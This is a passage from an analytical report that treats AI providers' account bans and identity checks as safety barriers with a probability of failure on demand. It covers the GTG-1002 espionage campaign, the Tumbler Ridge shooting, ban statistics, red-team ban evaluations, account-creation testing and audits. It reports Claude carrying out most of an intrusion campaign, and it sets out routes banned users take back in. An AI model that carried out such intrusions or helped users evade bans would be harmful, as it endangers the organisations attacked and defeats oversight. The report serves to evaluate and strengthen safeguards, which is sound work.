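A banned user may appeal. The provider may also report the user to the police, which is the only step that can affect what they do outside the service.

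### How much time a ban has

A ban prevents harm only if the provider detects the misuse, decides what to do and closes the account before the user has what they need.

A provider has almost no time to stop a single harmful answer by closing the account. The first detectable sign of misuse may be the request itself, and the model can finish its reply within seconds. Closing the account a minute later does not take the reply back, so only a safeguard that acts before the answer appears can help. An analyst should give account termination a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 in this scenario, however good the provider's staff are.

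By contrast, if a project needs 40 days of use and the provider takes five days to notice the misuse and another five to decide what to do, the user still has 30 days of work left when the account closes. This 10-day response would satisfy even the process-safety rule that a response should take no more than half the time available, here 20 days.

Real projects may produce something useful well before they end, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a long project in which a single subscriber, whom Anthropic believes to be a consultant for Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. An early ban might have prevented much of this, but closing the account once the platform was running would not have shut it down.

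A banned user also keeps the answers they have already copied. Anthropic lets banned consumers log in to export their data, although it may restrict the export after some violations. This is reasonable for people whose accounts hold innocent work, but it means someone who returns to continue their misuse may not have to start over.

### GTG-1002

The best-documented case of a provider closing accounts during an attack is the espionage campaign by GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

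Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and investigated over the next ten days, banning accounts as it identified them. Some accounts may therefore have stayed open for up to ten days after detection. The group had already launched its campaign when its sustained activity triggered detection, but Anthropic doesn't say when the operation began, so outsiders can't tell how long it ran.

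By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets, taken data from at least one technology company and collected login details from others. There was also evidence that it had passed its continuing access to other teams. Those teams could carry on without the banned accounts, and perhaps without Claude.

Ten days was a long time compared with the speed of this attack. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and break in, and two to six hours to extract a database and sort its contents. The two steps together took three to ten hours, so ten days would be enough to repeat them 24 to 80 times in sequence, and the group was working on several targets at once.

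For the organisations that the group breached, the bans came too late and had a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1. Anthropic's account doesn't support crediting the bans with saving the other 25 or so. Some may have had good defences, and Claude hindered the attackers by overstating its findings and sometimes reporting login details that didn't work. To credit the bans, an analyst would need to know which attacks were still under way when Anthropic closed the accounts and would otherwise have succeeded.

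Anthropic also notified affected organisations, which could then look for the intruders and shut them out. In a case like this, a warning is useful for longer than a ban because it can still help after the break-in, at least until the attackers have taken everything they want.

Afterwards Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber attacks and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Earlier detection is the right priority, since a faster decision is little use if the attacker has already taken the data. Earlier detection would matter for weaker attackers too. The Next Web also describes two people, apparently undergraduates in China, who used groups of AI agents against roughly 50 organisations and obtained citizens' records from a government agency.

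### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed six people at a secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's fullest account is a letter to Canada's AI minister from its vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 for breaking the policy but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

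Company staff debated whether to notify the police, according to Mother Jones (2026), and company leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold. One of the later lawsuits claims that the system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", as quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

OpenAI says it kept the threshold for alerting police high to protect users' privacy and avoid the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). Both concerns are legitimate. If most flags are wrong, a provider that passed them all on would send the police to thousands of harmless people, including novelists and teenagers making dark jokes. But a threshold that requires imminent danger also excludes people who are months away from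 acting, when there is the most time to intervene.

#### The second account

O'Leary confirms in the letter that the attacker opened a second account after the ban, and adds that OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, including those banned for violent activities. The system did not catch the attacker, and OpenAI found the second account only after the authorities had published her name.

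Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports that the shooter used her second account for about eight months, until the day of the shooting, and that much of the use concerned weapons and mass killings. The article relies on anonymous sources and on material from her chat history that the reporter reviewed. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions.

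OpenAI had plenty of time in this case, unlike Anthropic with GTG-1002. It closed the first account about eight months before the shooting, which would easily pass a response-window test. But the ban applied only to that account, and the person got another one. A provider that recorded only how quickly it closed the first account would have counted the case as a success.

It is much less certain that a lasting ban would have prevented the shooting. People have planned school shootings without chatbots, and she could have turned to another service. Plaintiffs in more than three dozen lawsuits claim that ChatGPT deepened her fixation on violence and pushed her towards the attack, which OpenAI denies. A referral to the police might have done more than any ban, because the police could have acted against her and not just her account, though nobody can say whether they would have.

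#### What changed afterwards

According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI now has mental health and behavioural experts assess difficult cases. It may also report a user even if they haven't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

According to the letter, dated 26 February 2026, OpenAI began refining its criteria several months earlier, so some of the changes may have been in force before the shooting. If they were, OpenAI apparently either did not recheck its old bans against the new criteria or did not reach this one in time. Adding such a review to any referral policy would take little extra work, since the provider has already identified the accounts.

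OpenAI also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, direct distressed users to local support, improve its detection of returning users and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags violence. It did not publish failure rates from before or after these commitments. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. DW reports that British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

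The authorities have responded mainly with investigations and legal action. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California over its failure to warn the police, and relays a claim that OpenAI never delivered its promised reforms. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has called for strict mandatory regulation, according to Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*. It isn't clear that any Canadian government has yet changed the rules on when an AI company must contact the police.

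Reporting is easier where the evidence is less ambiguous. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for child abuse material. About 84 per cent came from software that matches uploads to known images. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records 126,597 reports for the same period. There is no comparable set of known examples for conversations that precede a shooting, so those referrals will probably continue to depend on judgement.

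### What happens when banned users return

If a banned user can return, the ban only causes a delay, and the delay is easy to calculate. Let *N* be the number of days of use that a project needs, *b* the number of days before each ban, and *r* the number of days it takes to get a new account. Then:

delay = (N ÷ b − 1) × r

with N ÷ b rounded up to a whole number. Suppose a project needs 40 days of use, a ban comes after every 5, and a new account takes a day. The user needs eight accounts, with seven gaps between them:

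(40 ÷ 5 − 1) × 1 = 7 days

The project takes 47 days instead of 40. Few people willing to spend 40 days on something would abandon it because of one more week. The delay is a week only if the user waits for each ban before looking for a new account. Someone who already has several accounts would lose almost no time, and extra accounts can be bought cheaply.

The provider can lengthen the delay by banning people sooner or by making new accounts harder to get. The 30 days in the table are invented:

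| Ban comes after | Getting back in takes | Delay | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 1 day | 1 day | 41 days |
| 5 days | 1 day | 7 days | 47 days |
| 1 day | 1 day | 39 days | 79 days |
| 5 days | 30 days | 210 days | 250 days |
| 5 days | Impossible | No return | Stops after 5 days |

In the last two rows, the provider has verified every user's identity and recognises anyone it has banned, so the misuser can't just open another account. If they have no access to another identity, the project ends with 35 of its 40 days of work unfinished. If they can recruit other people to pass the check, each new identity gives them another five days, but finding the seven they need takes much longer than opening seven ordinary accounts.

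Recognition doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that the provider recognises a returning user 30 per cent of the time, that each return is independent, and that being recognised once ends the project. The user has to get through seven times:

0.7⁷ = 0.08

Only about 8 per cent would finish the project, so even a system that misses 70 per cent of returns would cut completions more than tenfold. Repetition helps the defender in this case, which is rare, because each return is another chance to detect the user.

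The result depends heavily on what happens to the people the provider recognises. If they can try again the next day, each successful return takes about 1.4 days on average (1 ÷ 0.7). The total delay rises from 7 days to 10, and everyone patient enough finishes. The returns may also not be independent. If the system misses the same 70 per cent of people every time, 70 per cent of projects succeed.

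Account termination doesn't help against a project that takes less than five days, because the user finishes before the first ban. It also works only if the provider checks the identity behind every account, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI does. Where a ban does cover every account a verified person opens, the ban and the identity check should count as one layer, because neither would have this effect by itself.

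### Stopping, delaying and deterring

A ban can stop the current attempt, delay the next one or discourage other people from trying. The table shows where each effect would enter the calculation and what is known about it in the two cases:

| Effect | Where it belongs | GTG-1002 | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping this attempt | PFD | Too late for a handful of targets, unknown for the rest | The attacker continued on a second account |
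| Delaying the next | Time needed for an attempt | Unknown | Short, because she soon returned |
| Deterring others | Initiating-event frequency | Unknown | Unknown |

A delay reduces harm only if something else happens in the meantime, such as the misuser losing patience or the police intervening. In a cyber attack, a week's delay may give the target time to fix the flaw that the attacker wanted to use. In a biological weapons project, it may change nothing. The credit that a delay deserves, if any, therefore depends on the scenario.

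Deterrence is as hard to measure for bans as it is for usage policies. The Tumbler Ridge case shows that a ban may not deter even the person banned. But one case is weak evidence of how bans affect other people, because those who give up after a ban don't make the news.

### What 11.4 million bans show

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. The earlier figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and from the August 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*:

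| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

(The last column divides one total by the other. Some appeals probably concern bans from the previous period.)

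Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. This may reflect more misuse, more users, better detection, or a count that includes more kinds of violation. Anthropic's 2025 pages mention only the usage policy as grounds for enforcement, while the 2026 pages add the terms of service and the rules on supported countries. Opening an account from an unsupported country is very different from asking about nerve agents, but the total doesn't separate the two.

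Even a detailed breakdown of the bans would not show how much misuse Anthropic missed. A provider that reports banning 9,000 dangerous users in a year would have missed 10 per cent of them if there were 10,000 in total, but 91 per cent if there were 100,000.

The number of bans can also rise when bans fail to keep a user out. The 40-day project in the earlier example succeeds despite seven bans, and the provider's statistics would count all seven as enforcement. If the provider had recognised the user at the first return and refused a new account, it would have counted only one. A falling number of bans could therefore mean better protection, or that the provider had stopped looking for misuse.

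More useful figures would include the time from a user's first serious violation to the ban, how much the user had obtained by then, and the share of banned users who return. Providers could estimate the time to a ban from their own logs. Missed misuse is harder to measure, but staff could search a random sample of unflagged accounts, within the limits of their privacy commitments. The sample would have to be very large because serious misuse is rare. If one account in 10,000 were dangerous, a sample of 10,000 would have a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

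### Wrongful bans

Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about 25 times as many as in the previous six months, while the number of bans grew only eightfold. Wider detection may have caught more innocent people. Anthropic may also have become more willing to admit mistakes, which would be an improvement.

There could have been far more than 42,000 wrongful bans, because there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would be mistakes. That estimate is probably too high, since people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. But some of them will have given up or moved to a competitor instead, and some of the rejected appeals may have been justified.

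Appeals can also take a while. Anthropic's help page warns of longer than normal response times following a recent launch. If Anthropic pauses an organisation because of unusual activity, even members whose own accounts are in good standing lose access to it until somebody reviews the case. A mistaken hold could harm a company that has built its work around Claude much more than a ban harms a misuser who has another account ready.

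Anthropic decides these appeals itself, so its reversal rate measures how often it changed its decision rather than how often it was wrong. Outside review has proved difficult even on ordinary online platforms. Appeals Centre Europe, a body that settles disputes between platforms and their users under EU law, needs to see the content behind a suspension to judge whether the suspension was fair. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms were unable or unwilling to provide that content in the vast majority of suspension cases. Conversations with a chatbot are often more private than social media posts, so AI providers may have a better excuse for refusing, and wrongly banned users may find it harder to prove that the ban was a mistake.

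## Testing access controls by trying to open accounts

In an account-creation test, testers try, with authorisation, to open or regain accounts that the rules should deny them. This is the most direct way to find out how often people get back in after a provider has shut them out, which counts of bans and appeals don't show. If 30 testers try and six get in, the observed probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.2.

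The test can only measure whether the controls refuse people they are supposed to refuse. A first-time misuser with a genuine passport breaks no rule by signing up, so a tester who did the same would learn only that sign-up works. Suitable test cases include banned users, applicants using false names, companies that an ownership rule excludes, and people who do no security work but apply for a trusted-access tier. Even if the controls refused every such applicant, the PFD in the earlier example would still be 0.8, because 80 of the 100 misusers used their own identity documents.

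### Setting up the test

The provider should authorise the test in writing, and any outside vendor that checks identities has to agree to it too. Outsiders who run the test without permission risk losing their accounts, because rules like OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing apply whatever their motives.

Testers need a class of attacker to imitate and a matching budget of time and money. A check that stops someone with an afternoon and $50 may not stop someone with a month and $10,000, and a report that omits the testers' budget can't support a PFD for either. One trial should cover everything a tester does within the budget, including retries, so that the result can be used with a frequency that counts people rather than attempts.

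Staff who handle applications should not know about a test, because they may then take more care than usual. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, began an undercover test of controls on radioactive materials in 2020. It did not tell the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), about the test until March 2022, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. A few senior people at an AI provider would have to know, if only because staff who spotted a tester might report them to the police.

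The provider also has to decide what counts as getting in before the test begins. An account that closes after an hour is useless for a 40-day project but lasts long enough to get one harmful answer. Getting in should therefore mean keeping access for as long as the scenario requires.

Testers paid a flat fee can give up early, and the access controls will then look strong because nobody tried hard to get past them. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for success, and paying participants in a public competition only for success. They would also drop contractors who do much worse than the rest and exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer, because shareholders would gain from a launch and therefore from a weak test.

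### The ban evaluation

Clymer and colleagues apply these ideas to account termination in what they call a ban evaluation. Closing testers' accounts during the main evaluation of the safeguards would give testers less time to look for weaknesses in the other safeguards and make the results more erratic. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds time to their scores for each ban. The added time makes their scores worse, so testers still have a reason to avoid bans.

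A separate team tries to get past the know-your-customer (KYC) check and regain access, and measures how long this takes. These testers can't use illegal routes, so experts adjust the measured time for what a real misuser might do. The developer then adds the adjusted time to the main scores.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A tester in the main evaluation needs 12 days and would have lost eight accounts along the way. The second team typically takes three days to regain access:

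12 + 8 × 3 = 36 days

If the experts believe that someone willing to break the law could return in one day, the total becomes:

12 + 8 × 1 = 20 days

The adjustment removes two thirds of the delay that the second team measured. The developer should publish both totals, because publishing only the 20 days would hide how much of the result came from judgement.

The average time to regain access can also mislead. If half of misusers regain access in an hour and the other half in ten days, the average is about five days, which is far from either group's time, and the fast half will probably cause most of the harm. The paper's model can account for such differences, but only if the ban evaluation has enough testers to detect them.

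Running the ban evaluation only once for a given set of KYC measures seems insufficient, because the price of a ready-made account can fall while the provider's own check stays the same, and the experts' adjustment would then be out of date. Clymer and colleagues say that one run is enough and that existing studies might already supply the answer. But their paper recommends continuous testing for the main evaluation, and the same reasoning applies here.

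The developer in the paper is hypothetical, so the paper provides a design but no measured delay. The best examples of measured results on customer checks come from other industries.

### Field tests in other industries

| What the testers wanted | What counted as getting through | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An anonymous company | The firm did not ask for proper identification | Almost half of firms |
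| Subsidised health insurance for 2025 | The marketplace approved the application | 19 of 20 |
| A radioactive materials licence, 2016 report | The regulator issued it | 1 of 3 |
| Radioactive material, 2022 report | The vendor accepted the order | 2 of 3 |
| DNA of a pandemic virus, 2023 | The firm shipped it | 36 of 38 |

In the largest test, described in *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients. The emails went to firms in 182 countries and asked for a company that nobody could trace to its owner. The team posed as 21 invented customers, according to Sharman's post *Global Shell Games* on the Global Anticorruption Blog (2014). Some looked harmless, while others looked like money launderers, corrupt officials or terrorist financiers. International rules require these firms to collect notarised photo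 identification, but a fifth asked for no photo identification, according to the University of Texas magazine Life & Letters (2014).

The team also randomised what the emails said. *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (2015) describes six versions, sent to 1,793 firms, that varied the money on offer, the mention of international or domestic law, and the customer's apparent risk. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) reports that offering to pay a premium made firms less likely to comply with the rules. Mentioning international law had no significant effect. Fewer firms replied to emails that showed signs of corruption, but compliance also fell.

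An AI provider could copy this design by sending in matched applicants who differ only in one warning sign. Unlike a test with only one kind of applicant, this could show whether its staff become stricter when they should.

The failure rate depends on whether it is calculated from all the firms approached or only those that replied. Suppose 100 firms receive an email, 60 ignore it, and 20 of the other 40 ask for no identification. The failure rate is 20 per cent of the firms approached but 50 per cent of those that replied. The 20 per cent figure is the right one for someone who sends a single email. Neither figure is a good guide to the chance of success for someone prepared to send a hundred emails, which takes little more effort than sending one.

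#### Twenty applicants who did not exist

The US government runs an online marketplace where people can buy subsidised health insurance. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports preliminary results from a test in which investigators invented 20 applicants and acted for them as ordinary consumers would. GAO first tried four of them in late 2024, and all four got cover. It then applied for 2025 cover for all 20. As of September 2025, the marketplace was still paying a total of more than $10,000 a month for 18 of them.

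Neither of the two failures was a refusal at sign-up. GAO dropped one application because an insurance broker stopped responding, and the marketplace cancelled another policy later, when the applicant did not send proof of citizenship. The PFD is 19 out of 19 for completed applications, 19 out of 20 for all applications, and 18 out of 20 for cover that lasted until September. The last figure is the most relevant to whether a misuser can keep an account.

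Two of the 2024 applications were made through the marketplace's own website and failed its first identity check, as GAO had expected, but the marketplace later cleared both. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have recorded a PFD of zero for a process that let everyone through. The marketplace also requested documents from some of the 2024 applicants, but set deadlines that fell after their cover had ended, so this control could not have worked in time.

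In another case, the marketplace notified GAO that it had confirmed an applicant's income from submitted documents, but GAO had not submitted any. An auditor who relied on the marketplace's records could have counted that check as completed.

GAO warns that its results can't be generalised to everyone who enrols, but they are consistent with its similar tests for 2014 to 2016. The agency that runs the marketplace says it is addressing the weaknesses.

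#### Three rounds with the nuclear regulator

Licensing of radioactive materials is a rare case in which access controls have been tested repeatedly. In 2007 GAO reported that investigators using fictitious companies had obtained a licence from the NRC and altered it to arrange purchases of a dangerous quantity of material. They also tried in Maryland, which issues its own licences, but state officials told the fake company that inspectors would have to visit its premises as part of a seven-month process, and the attempt went no further (PBS News Hour, 2007).

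In the next round, GAO tried three times to obtain a licence, and White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, pointed out that only one attempt succeeded. GAO again altered the licence and used it to place orders that could have brought it twice the authorised quantity. Three attempts are too few to show whether licensing had improved much, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate at which such attempts succeed runs from about 1 to 91 per cent.

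In the third round, in 2022, GAO bypassed the regulator by setting up five shell companies and sending forged licences directly to vendors. Two vendors accepted them, and a third order failed because the licence was recognisably fraudulent. The result is hard to compare with the one from 2016 because GAO was testing a different control. But the change was sensible, since a real buyer would also avoid the step that had become harder. A provider that improves its sign-up page and then retests only that page may miss misusers who have moved to a reseller.

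#### Disguised orders for DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA to order often screen both the customer and the requested sequence. In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee how his team had tested this screening with the FBI's approval. The team ordered DNA of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 firms, using a pseudonym and an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. UNMC quotes the researchers' conclusion that nearly all the screening practices in use in October 2023 failed to reject "lightly disguised orders".

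Esvelt said that everything the firms did was legal, that no law regulated DNA synthesis, and that the firms' trade group had asked Congress for regulation. Nobody was telling the firms which researchers were legitimate. The result therefore shows that dangerous orders got through, but not that 36 firms broke a rule. An AI provider can avoid this ambiguity if, before the testers apply, it writes down which applicants its staff should refuse.

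The test also can't show which check failed, because the customer and the order were both suspicious. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a project, planned for 2024 and 2025, that would vary the two separately. If a firm rejects a suspicious customer who places a harmless order, its customer check has some effect. EBRC (2025) later recommended to the US government that trusted third parties carry out such tests of the whole process.

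### How many clean trials a claim needs

Showing that a check is weak takes far fewer trials than showing that it is strong. GAO's first four applicants all succeeded, which was enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the PFD for applications like these was at least 0.47, provided that the trials were independent.

If the true PFD is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all end in refusal is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

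upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Five clean trials, as in some of the alarm drills, give an upper limit of 0.45. Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean trials that a claim needs:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a PFD of 0.1 this comes to 28.4, so 29 trials. For 0.01 it is 299. If some testers get in, the provider can still support the claim, but it needs a larger test:

| Testers who get in | Trials needed for a PFD below 0.1 | Trials needed for a PFD below 0.01 |
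|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

The provider has to choose a row of the table before the test starts. If it planned 29 trials, had one failure and then added 17 more trials, it would be giving itself a second chance that the table doesn't allow for. Discarding failed tests is worse, because a check with a true PFD of 0.1 has only a 5 per cent chance of passing a single 29-trial test but a 38 per cent chance of passing at least once if the provider runs the test ten times.

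Fairly good checks also often fail the 29-trial test. A check with a true PFD of 0.05, half the maximum the claim allows, would have at least one failure, and so fail the test, 77 per cent of the time. A check with a PFD of 0.01 would pass three times out of four. A provider that expects a few failures should therefore plan for 46 or 61 trials from the start.

These numbers apply to one attacker class and one way of getting an account. For a credit of 0.1 against skilled individuals, a provider might need 29 clean trials with borrowed identities, 29 with forged ones and 29 with front companies, or 87 in all. If the provider mixed all three in a single set of 29, it could miss the weakest route.

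Many providers can't afford the 299 trials needed for the stronger claim. If each tester can spend the full $10,000 budget of a skilled individual, 29 trials cost up to $290,000 and 299 cost up to about $3 million, before wages. The larger test may also be pointless if the process depends on a human decision, because 29 clean trials already support a failure probability of 0.1, the limit for human responses in layer of protection analysis (LOPA).

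### Thirty tries with one method

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent. If software rejects a forgery once, it will probably reject an identical copy, so submitting the same forgery 30 times provides little more evidence than submitting it once.

A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If testers use each method *m* times, and *ρ* measures how similar the results within one method are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same), then:

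effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With three methods and ten tries at each, 30 clean trials are worth:

| Similarity (ρ) | Effective trials | Upper limit on the PFD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.63 |

Even slight similarity is enough to lose the tenfold credit. The provider can't estimate *ρ* from a run in which every attempt failed, because the results don't vary. It would have to use earlier tests in which some testers got in. If it has none, the cautious choice is to count methods instead of attempts.

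Results can also be similar because the same reviewer handled every application or because all the trials took place in one quiet week. Testers who compare notes also make the trials less independent, and a bonus for success encourages this. Banning all contact would be unrealistic, because misusers also share what they learn. One solution is to keep most testers apart for the statistical estimate and let a second group cooperate to see how much better it does.

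The DNA test had the opposite design, with 38 firms and apparently one campaign at each. That works well for judging an industry, but it gives one trial per firm, so a firm that refused to ship could claim only that its PFD was below 0.95.

### After a vendor or threshold changes

A test result applies only to the system the testers faced. If the provider switches to another identity vendor, the old trials don't show how well the new one spots forgeries. Changing a setting can also make the results out of date. For example, a provider that gets too many complaints from honest users might set the software to accept less certain face matches, which would also make it easier for impostors to get through. Any change like this should cancel the old credit until testers repeat the trials for the routes it affects.

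Access controls can change without anyone deciding to change them, as with the technical problem in OpenAI's Daybreak verification. Vendors update their software, and new staff replace experienced reviewers. A provider therefore needs to do some testing even when it believes nothing has changed.

Small tests can catch sudden failures in access controls. Five trials are too few to support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, but if a fault raises the PFD to 0.5, they have a 97 per cent chance of revealing it. They are worse at detecting gradual decline. If the PFD rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the controls will still block all five testers about a third of the time. A provider could run five trials a month, and the full set once a year and after every major change.

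Retests should try new methods as well as the ones that worked last time. The provider will have put in fixes for the old methods, so their failure shows only that those fixes work. Clymer and colleagues have a similar concern about the main evaluation, so they limit how far the developer may train its safeguards on testers' requests, to avoid fitting the safeguards too closely to one team. For account creation, the easiest precaution is to hire some new testers for each retest.

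Adopting a new rule doesn't remove the need to retest. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) combines a record of how countries' rules on company formation changed between 1990 and 2015 with repeated field experiments on what firms actually do. A provider could do the same on a smaller scale by testing before and after it tightens a policy.

### What testers may not do

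A provider can allow testers to deceive its own staff, but not to forge a passport, buy a stolen account or use a stranger's identity, because those acts wrong other people or break the law. GAO could send counterfeit documents to a federal marketplace because it was investigating on behalf of Congress, but private testers generally can't count on similar protection.

The results are therefore more informative when testers get in than when they fail. If law-abiding testers get in 20 per cent of the time, criminals can probably do at least as well. If no tester gets in, the provider has learned only how its check performs against people who obey the law, who are a poor model for organised criminals. Suppose no tester gets in during 29 trials, which supports a PFD below 0.1 for the legal routes, but experts think half of a criminal group's members could buy a working account. The PFD for the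 group is then at least 0.5, a figure that comes from the experts' guess rather than the trials.

Laboratory tests can fill part of the gap, since a government laboratory can lawfully obtain forged documents and try them on a vendor's system. For accounts that are for sale, market prices give some evidence of how hard they are to get. A provider can also assume that the illegal step has succeeded, and test what follows. It could create a genuine account, give it to a tester as though the tester had bought it, and measure how long its systems take to detect the new user. This would show how long a bought account remains useful, but not how easily a misuser can buy one.

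Testers also have to avoid causing the harm the control is meant to prevent. GAO paid for the radioactive material and then refused the shipments on delivery. Similarly, an AI tester who reaches a restricted tier can prove it with a harmless request.

Field tests also take up the time of people who haven't agreed to take part. *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (2013) reports that a university ethics board cleared the company-formation study before the researchers wrote to any firms. At an AI provider, 300 false applications could delay honest applicants and appeals, which is another reason not to run a larger test than the claim requires.

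## What an outside auditor can check, and what the law requires

A provider that has tested its access controls can claim a probability of failure on demand (PFD) for them, but outsiders have little reason to trust the figure until someone independent has seen the test results. An auditor could compare the claim with those results and confirm that the controls haven't changed since the tests, as auditors do at chemical plants. Providers probably already have most of the records this would take. But no American or European law passed so far appears to require a provider to produce a failure rate for any of these measures.

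### The records behind each measure

| Measure | Records an auditor would need | Probably kept already? | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Dated versions, and a list of customers with exceptions | Yes | The policy, but exceptions only in general terms |
| Identity verification | Result of each check, staff overrides, types of account that skip it | Yes, apart from deleted images | Accepted documents, but not how many people fail |
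| Trusted access | Reason for each approval, and every account that can use the restricted model | Accounts yes, reasons less certain | Eligibility rules |
| Account termination | Times of the first violation, the flag, the decision and the closure, plus any later accounts | Times yes, later accounts only if the provider found them | Totals for bans and appeals |
| All of these | Every test result, a named owner, a log of changes | Owners and changes probably, tests unknown | Rarely |

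The third column is partly inference from how the services work, because providers publish little about their internal records.

Policy versions are the easiest item to check. The auditor needs the date of each version, because a count of violations means little without knowing what counted as a violation at the time. Exceptions are harder to check, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish a list of customers who have them.

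The auditor also needs to know the share of accounts on which somebody has switched a control off. Such an exception disables the control for that account, just as a closed manual valve can disable the relief valve next to it.

Auditors need to sample staff overrides separately. Suppose a provider has 10,000 verified users, and staff approved 50 of them by hand after the software refused them. An auditor who picks 100 users at random has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none of the 50, and could wrongly conclude that the software makes every decision. OpenAI says it doesn't override results manually, so its auditor would only have to confirm that no such cases exist.

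For a trusted-access programme, the most useful check may be to compare the list of accounts that can use the restricted model with the list of accounts the provider approved. If 5,000 accounts have access but the provider approved only 4,960, the other 40 need an explanation. This comparison might have revealed the Daybreak accounts that OpenAI removed in November after a fault in its verification process, if the fault left them without a recorded approval. It would miss outsiders who use a contractor's login, as may have happened with Mythos Preview, because the contractor's account is on both lists.

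An auditor of account termination should ask for the full distribution of response times. Suppose a provider closes 90 of 100 flagged accounts within an hour and takes 20 days to close the rest. For a project with a ten-day response window, one misuser in ten finishes before the account closes, even though the median response time is an hour and the average is about two days. Response times should also be measured from the first detectable sign of misuse, which may come well before the flag. To find that sign, the provider could run its current detection software over any old conversations it still has from banned users.

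An auditor can use the log of changes to check quickly, without any personal data, whether a test is still current. If the last account-creation test was in March and the identity vendor updated its software in June, the credit has lapsed until someone repeats the test.

Most of these records show whether staff followed the procedure. If an auditor picks 59 approvals at random and finds no missing steps, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that staff skipped a step in fewer than 5 per cent of all approvals. But all 59 people approved could be misusers with genuine passports. The auditor needs the test results, including any runs the provider failed or abandoned, to learn how often the check admits people it should refuse.

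### Records that privacy law restricts

Passport images and face data are the most sensitive records on the list. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify people, and it forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it. Illinois requires companies to destroy face data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. It also restricts sharing the data without consent. An auditor who arrives two years after an identity check may therefore find that the provider has already deleted the evidence, as the law required.

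Most of the audit doesn't require images. For each check, a provider could record the date, the outcome, the software version, the type of document and whether a person intervened. These records are still personal data if they identify the customer, but leaking them would be much less dangerous than leaking an image of a face. An auditor could use them to count overrides and check response times, but couldn't re-examine a passport for forgery, so evidence about how well the checks detect forgeries has to come from laboratory tests.

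Conversations are harder to check. The auditor can't judge whether a ban came late without seeing what the person had already obtained. If the provider doesn't store a business customer's conversations, the auditor can examine only the automated monitoring and its alerts.

### What developers claim in their own documents

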